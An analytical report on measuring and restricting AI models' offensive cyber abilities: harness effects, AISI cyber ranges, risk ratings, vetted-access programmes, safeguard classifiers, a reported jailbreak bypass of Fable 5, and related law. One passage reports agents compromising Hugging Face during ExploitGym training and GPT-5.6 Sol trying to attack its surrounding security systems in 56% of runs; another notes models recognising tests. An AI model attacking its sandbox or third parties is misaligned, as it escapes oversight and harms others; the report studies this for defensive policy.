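Suppose *R*(*s*) is a model's chance of completing a certain attack in set-up *s*. Testers try a collection of set-ups, *T*. The collection of all possible set-ups, *A*, includes everything in *T* and every harness that people build after the model's release. The best result in *T* can't exceed the best result in *A*:

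max { *R*(*s*) : *s* in *T* } ≤ max { *R*(*s*) : *s* in *A* }

For example, testers might try two harnesses, in which a model completes the attack 10% and 20% of the time. If someone later builds a harness in which it succeeds 50% of the time, attackers can get 50%, but the best tested result stays at 20% until someone tests again. The success rate available to attackers rises whenever someone builds a better harness, and it doesn't fall as long as people can still use the model and the harness.

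The inequality compares true success rates against the same target. Measured rates can be too high by luck, and a real company may be harder to attack than a practice network. If a company's defenders would stop four out of five of the attacks that succeed with the 50% harness, the model's chance of success there is 10%. The testers' figure of 20% would then overstate the danger to that company, even though it understates what the model can do.

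Testers can narrow the gap between the capability they measure and the capability available to users by using strong harnesses, large budgets and many attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has 15 cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and counts a range as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would solve a range about 81% of the time by this measure. The measure is sensible for attackers who can keep trying, but less so for those whose first failure would alert the target.

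Testers can also compare several harnesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a harness that coordinates several agents, alongside six existing agents and ten security professionals, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A live network is more realistic than a simulated range, but testers can't easily reset it and repeat the same attack, so ranges are more practical for comparing one model with the next.

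### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Capture-the-flag contests mostly test one skill at a time, whereas this range also tests whether a model can sustain an attack across many machines.

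In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In a 32-step attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model with a 96.3% chance at each step would complete all 32 in 30% of its attempts. Raising the chance at each step to 98.5% would roughly double the completion rate, to 62%. Real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, but the calculation shows how much a harness might raise the completion rate just by helping a model recover from occasional mistakes.

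AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results. It treats the result as a minimum, describing the model as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

AISI later ran open-weight models on its ranges. The Decoder points out that these tests can't distinguish a model that lacks the technical skills from one that can't keep to a plan through a long attack. The second kind of model could become much more dangerous in a better harness, because an orchestrator could do some of the planning for it. AISI also says it hadn't tuned the tests for open-weight models, so the results may slightly understate what those models can do.

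By then, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, so the range could measure little further improvement.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for corporate, management and research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in.

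The models started with a computer on the network but no login details. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no other guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. The older GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and succeeded every time. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it could complete most of The Last Ones.

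Twelve successes are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable in this set-up. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row in only about one in twenty such tests, so the true rate is probably higher.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in the title of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

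These medians show how much a test's result can depend on its token or time limit. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used 73.1 million tokens or more. Unless the model had adapted by using fewer tokens, a limit of 70 million would have cut its score from 12 successes to six at most. Similarly, a 24-hour limit would have cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 11 to five at most. Testers with those limits would have concluded that the range was still a serious obstacle.

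The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools to get past the defences. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's good results on The Last Ones came partly from following a planted chain of weaknesses, which is easier than devising an attack where nobody has planned one.

Zorz's account of AISI's technical report doesn't make clear whether one agent or several did the work in each run, so we can't tell from it how much orchestration contributed. Epoch AI explains that in AISI's two earlier ranges, a single agent starts on the network and has to find and carry out the whole attack. If Zero Energy worked the same way, a team of agents might do the job faster or more cheaply. AISI says a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the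 models would help a human attacker.

The Zero Energy range reached its ceiling on first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." ExploitBench has also reached its ceiling, with OpenAI reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. When two models both succeed on every attempt, testers can compare them only by speed and cost. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less.

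### Why the ranges can overstate the danger

Nobody was defending either network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took more than 15 hours, during which a security team at a real company could have noticed it.

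It matters whether a test includes defenders, because models seem to have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the AI testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the company's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A range (a simulated network for testing attacks) without defenders can show that models have become better at breaking in, but not how much their lack of improvement at evasion would hold an attacker back. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders for a similar reason, and also because models may soon solve all the ranges that lack them.

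A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's outward-facing machines, though they still had to obtain administrative control without any login details. AISI's results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do from a favourable position inside a network than of whether they could have broken in from outside.

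AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have benefited from flaws that a company with up-to-date systems would have fixed.

Some differences from real networks could make Zero Energy harder to attack. It had none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit, and no employees for them to trick. It also had none of the cloud identity services that most organisations use to manage logins. Those services could help or hinder an attacker, so success rates on the range don't apply to a typical company.

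AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. *Zero Energy*'s technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results therefore don't reflect public use. Switching safeguards off makes sense when the purpose is to find out what a model can do, since refusals would hide its abilities. But ordinary customers would find it harder to get the same help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards on cyberattacks.

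Tests can also miss dangers that arise when one attacker follows another. In RAND's experiments, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Evaluators usually give each model a fresh copy of the network, which makes comparisons fair but doesn't show the risk to a company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

### Different versions of one model

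Testers may receive a different version of a model from the one customers get. Some early benchmark results for Mythos Preview, for example, came from a mid-development version that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Epoch AI points out that people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have been right about the weaker version, which was the one they were discussing.

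AISI's ranges show a similar difference. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested first. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

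Each version made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference between their scores. If both had the same 45% chance of completing The Last Ones, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the April version also scores well ahead on Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks, so a real improvement is more likely.

Failing a test doesn't always mean a model lacks the skill being tested. On Cooling Tower, the first version got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI noted that this result therefore didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

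GPT-6.2 Astra's results also come from a pre-release version, which AISI tested between 10 and 13 November. Nothing in those results suggests that the released version is much different, but Mythos Preview shows why evaluators should repeat at least the most important tests on the final model. If time is short, a few long runs with a strong harness would be more useful than repeating benchmarks on which both versions score near the maximum.

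### How companies turn results into risk ratings

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links a model's abilities to the precautions it requires. For cyberattacks, the rating above "High" is "Critical", and OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach it:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
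- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out Critical. This approach is sensible because tests can understate what a model can do. If a company waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, it would be treating every weakness of its own harness as a weakness of the model.

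AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy resembles the second part of OpenAI's definition quite closely, since the models received only a goal and devised their own attack on a hardened network. The main doubts are whether the network counts as well defended, given that the models got in through its router and nobody was monitoring it, and whether success in one simulation would carry over to real targets.

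Irregular's assessment is more cautious. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or may have used different harnesses and budgets. If their targets were equally well defended, AISI's success would be stronger evidence than Irregular's failure, because one working set-up is enough to show that the model has the ability. But AISI's mistake with the router makes it hard to assume that the targets were equally well defended.

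Anthropic has relied more on comparisons between models. In 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but none for cyberattacks. In June 2026, Anthropic published Claude Mythos 5 with a system card, a document of test results, which describes the model as the company's most capable on cyber tasks. Epoch AI quotes the card as placing the model "far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, though only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview".

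This kind of comparison is useful for deciding whether a new model adds much to the risk, but less so for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. A fixed threshold avoids that problem only if evaluators can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

Neither approach provides much evidence about teams of agents. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify a harness, so a model that directed copies of itself through a new attack could presumably qualify. But Epoch AI's descriptions of the two companies' tests mention only repeated attempts, not teams. Repeated attempts give a model more chances, while agents in a team can also use what the others have learned. Anthropic used many agents when it searched OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, but none of them directed the others.

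A High rating for a single agent may therefore be too low for a team of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy in AISI's set-up. It is still unknown whether it would fail with an orchestrator that kept records, checked results and assigned new agents to each promising lead. This matters because the model is already on sale.

### Testing released models again

The inequality is a strong reason to retest released models when better harnesses appear. The rise in attacks after ARTEX appeared suggests that the concern is practical as well as theoretical.

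Retesting is cheap once a range exists. A dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000 in model use, at the median of $168 each. Building the range costs much more, but evaluators need one anyway to test new models. They would also need people to set up the new harness and check that the successes were real.

Retesting an older model can also increase confidence in a result. AISI included the older GPT-5.6 Sol in its Zero Energy tests, and that model's failures helped show that the newer models' success reflected a real change rather than an easy range. Without this comparison, the router mistake would have been a more plausible explanation for the 23 successes.

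Evaluators have more reason to keep testing an older model if it has weaker safeguards or costs much less to run than newer ones, since attackers may then prefer it. If few people use the older model and it is no cheaper than its successor, there is a persuasive case for focusing on the newest models, because new models soon overtake old ones. Falling prices also matter even when the harness stays the same, because an attacker with a fixed budget can afford longer runs or more of them.

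Attackers might also learn from a retest which harness to use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by telling the developer first and by publishing the result and the budget but not the harness's design. They would still have to test the model with harnesses similar to those attackers have, because a private harness that nobody else could build would reveal more about the model's potential but less about the immediate danger.

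No one can test every model in every new harness. A reasonable policy would be to retest when a new harness substantially raises several models' scores, when attackers start to use one widely, or when a large price cut makes much bigger searches affordable. Evaluators could start with the most capable models still in wide use, compare the old and new harnesses at the same budget, and then repeat the test with a larger budget to see whether the scores are still rising.

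Companies can also leave a margin for improvements they haven't tested. In Google's experiments, moving from a single agent to a team added about 15 percentage points on CyberGym. A company that saw similar gains on its own tests could treat a model within 15 points of a threshold as having crossed it. The right margin is uncertain because the gains from better harnesses vary widely between models and tasks. The company would still need to retest occasionally to check whether its margin was large enough.

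If a retest shows more risk than earlier tests did, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten safeguards or restrict access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but defenders could still learn from the retest what to expect from it.

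## Restricted access, safeguards and open-weight models

A company with a powerful new model can give it to selected organisations, add safeguards and sell it to everyone, or publish its parameters for anyone to download. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests.

Orchestration makes this choice harder because the company has to decide before anyone knows what the model can do in future harnesses. If a new harness makes the model more dangerous than expected, a company that has admitted only 50 organisations can at least delay admitting more.

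### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

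By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

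Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members in June were therefore at most about 0.1% of that number.

In August, Anthropic began offering results from Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to organisations that couldn't use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the model scan their code and suggest patches. They see the findings but can't give the model other instructions, such as to build an exploit. Anthropic also keeps control of the harness, so customers can't move the model into a more dangerous one.

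Anthropic widened direct access in October, when it moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
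| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Former Glasswing members have Specialized Access. Every access level includes Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by level, and bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. In six months, Anthropic went from limiting access to about 50 organisations it had chosen to accepting applications from any independent researcher with a passport and a paid account.

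The price has fallen too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the version released in November. The same budget buys just over three times as many tokens as at Mythos Preview's price, which matters to anyone running hundreds of agents.

### OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's first programme of this kind, its models refused fewer requests from defenders who had proved their identity. OpenAI still prohibited these defenders from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without permission. Members included US Bank and the security company SpecterOps, which later helped the UK's AISI build its Zero Energy range. OpenAI also gave the model GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),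 so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* announced two levels of access. CyberScoop reports that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and was meant for most defenders. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained more specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities, for teams that carry out authorised attacks.

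When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave a small group of testers access to the model's full security abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. The company also regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it commercial as well as security reasons to admit a customer.

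Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has given AI companies new power, because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that one of these companies turns down may lose business to an equally skilled rival with a better model.

### How much a head start is worth

Restricted access is supposed to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models at the level of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That would give defenders 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

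Five months after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scores higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Astra came with safeguards, so its release didn't give every attacker those abilities. But it shows that one company's restrictions can delay wider access only until a competitor releases a comparable model.

Critics reply that public models can already do much of the same work, and the replications by Vidoc, Fort and Provos partly support this. But those experiments mostly tested finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits. Restricting access to it therefore probably denied attackers more help with building exploits than with finding flaws.

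A head start also helps little if nobody can install the fixes in time. At the pace they kept until November, maintainers would need another year to fix only about a quarter of the unfixed open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported. The case for restricting access is stronger for the partners' own software, because they can fix it themselves.

Restricted access can also be misused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope among the risks from trusted users. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to use multi-factor authentication, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived access keys even at the lowest level. An attacker who steals a key that expires within a week has much less time to use it.

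Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent it from causing harm during development. OpenAI describes an incident in which agents taking the ExploitGym test compromised the systems of a third party, the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved in the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard ExploitGym task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that models sometimes recognise a test, so this result doesn't guarantee that Astra would behave the same way elsewhere.

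### Public models with safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive security work when the classifiers were set to block requests outright, but nobody tried to get round the safeguards in those tests. Outside researchers separately spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them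 so slow and expensive that it can catch the people using them.

The classifiers mainly restrict the capabilities that the newest models add. When Fable 5 launched, the older Claude Opus 4.6, which is also good at finding vulnerabilities, had no classifiers that blocked security requests. Someone can therefore make an older model more dangerous by building a better harness around it, without facing the newer model's safeguards.

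Later public models depend even more on their safeguards. In Anthropic's November results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 61.7%. Public access to the strongest security abilities depends increasingly on the safeguards on models people can buy, and less on which models companies hold back.

OpenAI uses trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later checks for misuse. In its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, 41% of requests got through with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8.5% with Astra.

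That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. According to the system card, OpenAI used attacker models to write its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those earlier models, so they were bound to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style. The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers, which should stop some of the requests that the model accepts.

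Cloudflare found that a model's own refusals are inconsistent. This makes them a poor safeguard, because they can unpredictably let an attacker through or stop a defender. That is a good reason to add classifiers, though they make mistakes too.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

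Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that older models didn't already offer. However, Anthropic was defending its own product and so had an interest in finding such evidence.

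Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming and debugging requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". Suppose 1,000 security requests include ten harmful ones. A cautious setting might block all ten along with 400 harmless requests, while a looser one blocks eight along with 100. Whether the cautious setting is worthwhile depends on how much damage the two additional harmful requests could lead to, and how easily the people who made the 300 additional harmless ones can get help elsewhere.

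### Watching accounts as well as requests

Work is harder to judge request by request when an orchestrator divides it among many agents. A user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful attack, sometimes across several accounts and products, so OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns.

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it won't train models on the data. The rule is still a drawback for companies whose code or contracts are confidential. Some customers have exemptions, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run the same checks on data stored on a customer's own infrastructure.

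Repeated attempts are another reason to monitor accounts. If each of ten disallowed requests independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. By the tenth attempt, account monitoring would show any earlier refusals, which a check of that request alone would miss.

Account checks are sometimes wrong too. If 100 of a million accounts belonged to attackers, a monitor that flagged 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to an attacker, so banning them all would be hard to justify. OpenAI instead makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, including most requests that could serve either attack or defence, and gives its monitors more of the surrounding context. This is milder than a ban, but it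 affects security professionals most, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack.

### What refusals cost defenders

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. This overall rate is a poor measure of how often they interrupt security work. If 2% of sessions involved security and the classifiers interrupted all of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 2%.

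The complaints suggest that the burden is considerable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. AppSec Santa (2026) cites a practitioner who asked Claude Code to help analyse malware that targeted Claude Code itself. The tool refused and directed the user to Anthropic's verification programme. This is one person's recollection, but Anthropic now permits this kind of malware analysis at its lowest level of access.

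Verification helps, but an organisation under attack may not have two days to wait for a decision. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users can still be blocked from doing permitted work. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme's models for clients, which adds about a week.

OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raised the scores of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% on a test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. This suggests that vetted access can remove most obstacles to routine defensive work, at least on OpenAI's own tasks.

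Anthropic also reports fewer wrongly blocked requests for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to intervene than those of the less capable Opus 5. The company gives no rate for security professionals, so outsiders cannot tell how often their requests are still wrongly blocked.

Interruptions cause particular problems for a system that directs many agents. OpenAI warns that its monitors may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. If a harness records the stopped task as a search with no findings, it will treat unexamined code as clean, as Cloudflare's harness once did after server errors. Defenders therefore need harnesses that recognise a refusal and reassign the work, perhaps to a different model or to a person.

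### Open weights and resold access

The provider of a hosted model runs classifiers, checks accounts and records use on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without these safeguards unless they add their own. Refusals trained into the model remain, but the user controls its parameters and can change this behavior with further training.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer on the day it received the order. No government or company could have done the same to an open-weight model already stored on thousands of private computers.

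Open-weight models also have strong advantages for defenders. An organisation can run the model on confidential code without sending it to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model or refuse a request during an incident. Provos used GLM 5.1 to find an 18-year-old flaw, which shows that such models can already do useful defensive work.

How far open models trail depends on the task. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. But those flaws were easy enough for much older models, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 is close to Fable 5 on difficult ones. A lag measured in a standard harness can also shrink without a new model if somebody builds a harness that better suits the open model.

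Anthropic also tries to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers route suspected attempts to Opus 4.8. If distillation succeeded, near-frontier abilities could spread through models without safeguards, including open-weight ones.

Resold access, which the NCSC has seen attackers use, also weakens restrictions, because a provider may have verified the person who opened an account without knowing who sends the requests. If a reseller serves many customers through one account, their activity is mixed together, which makes an attack harder to recognise from the account's pattern of use. The provider can cut off access by banning the account, which it couldn't do with a downloaded model, but the reseller may have other accounts.

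Anthropic's rules for vetted users make resale riskier for verified members, but do nothing to limit access to older models that never required verification. The two higher levels require company accounts and devices that the organisation controls, and limit the number of users. Members who provide the models' abilities to customers without approval can lose their access.

### What the law requires

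California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

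SB 53 covers only the most extreme cyberattacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. People approved the key steps of each attack in GTG-1002's campaign, so the campaign might not have met the oversight condition even if it had caused far more damage.

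The law also identifies advanced models by whether their training used more than 10^26 operations. A better harness doesn't change the amount of computation used in training. Developers must publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but a harness built by somebody else doesn't seem to trigger this duty because it doesn't modify the model.

Disclosure can still help, because once a company has published a framework, outsiders can ask whether its tests included teams of agents and whether it plans to repeat those tests. But publishing a framework doesn't make it adequate, and neither law puts duties on an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

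### Who should be able to stop a release

The order against Fable 5 used export controls, which governments usually apply to goods and technology leaving the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

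In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objects that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argues that every current safeguard has narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model over one such weakness would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

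The government's main argument is speed. If a bypass did expose the full abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could do a lot of damage during a long review, and a hosted model can return once the review is over. In this case, the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. A law could allow a short emergency suspension and require the government to present its evidence soon afterwards. This would address much of Anthropic's objection and still let the government act quickly.

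Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The bypass in Amazon's report would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work.

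A shared scale would make it easier to decide which bypasses justify urgent action. But a score measured against existing tools falls as those tools improve, even if the danger to the public doesn't. How much ability a bypass adds also depends on the harness, so one that looks minor in a single conversation should be tested with a team of agents before anyone dismisses it. The companies drafting the scale sell or distribute models it would apply to, which is a good reason to give government testers such as CAISI and AISI a say in the scores.

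Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, and wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such large security projects. For now, Anthropic decides which defenders qualify for its programme and can withdraw their access at its sole discretion. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.
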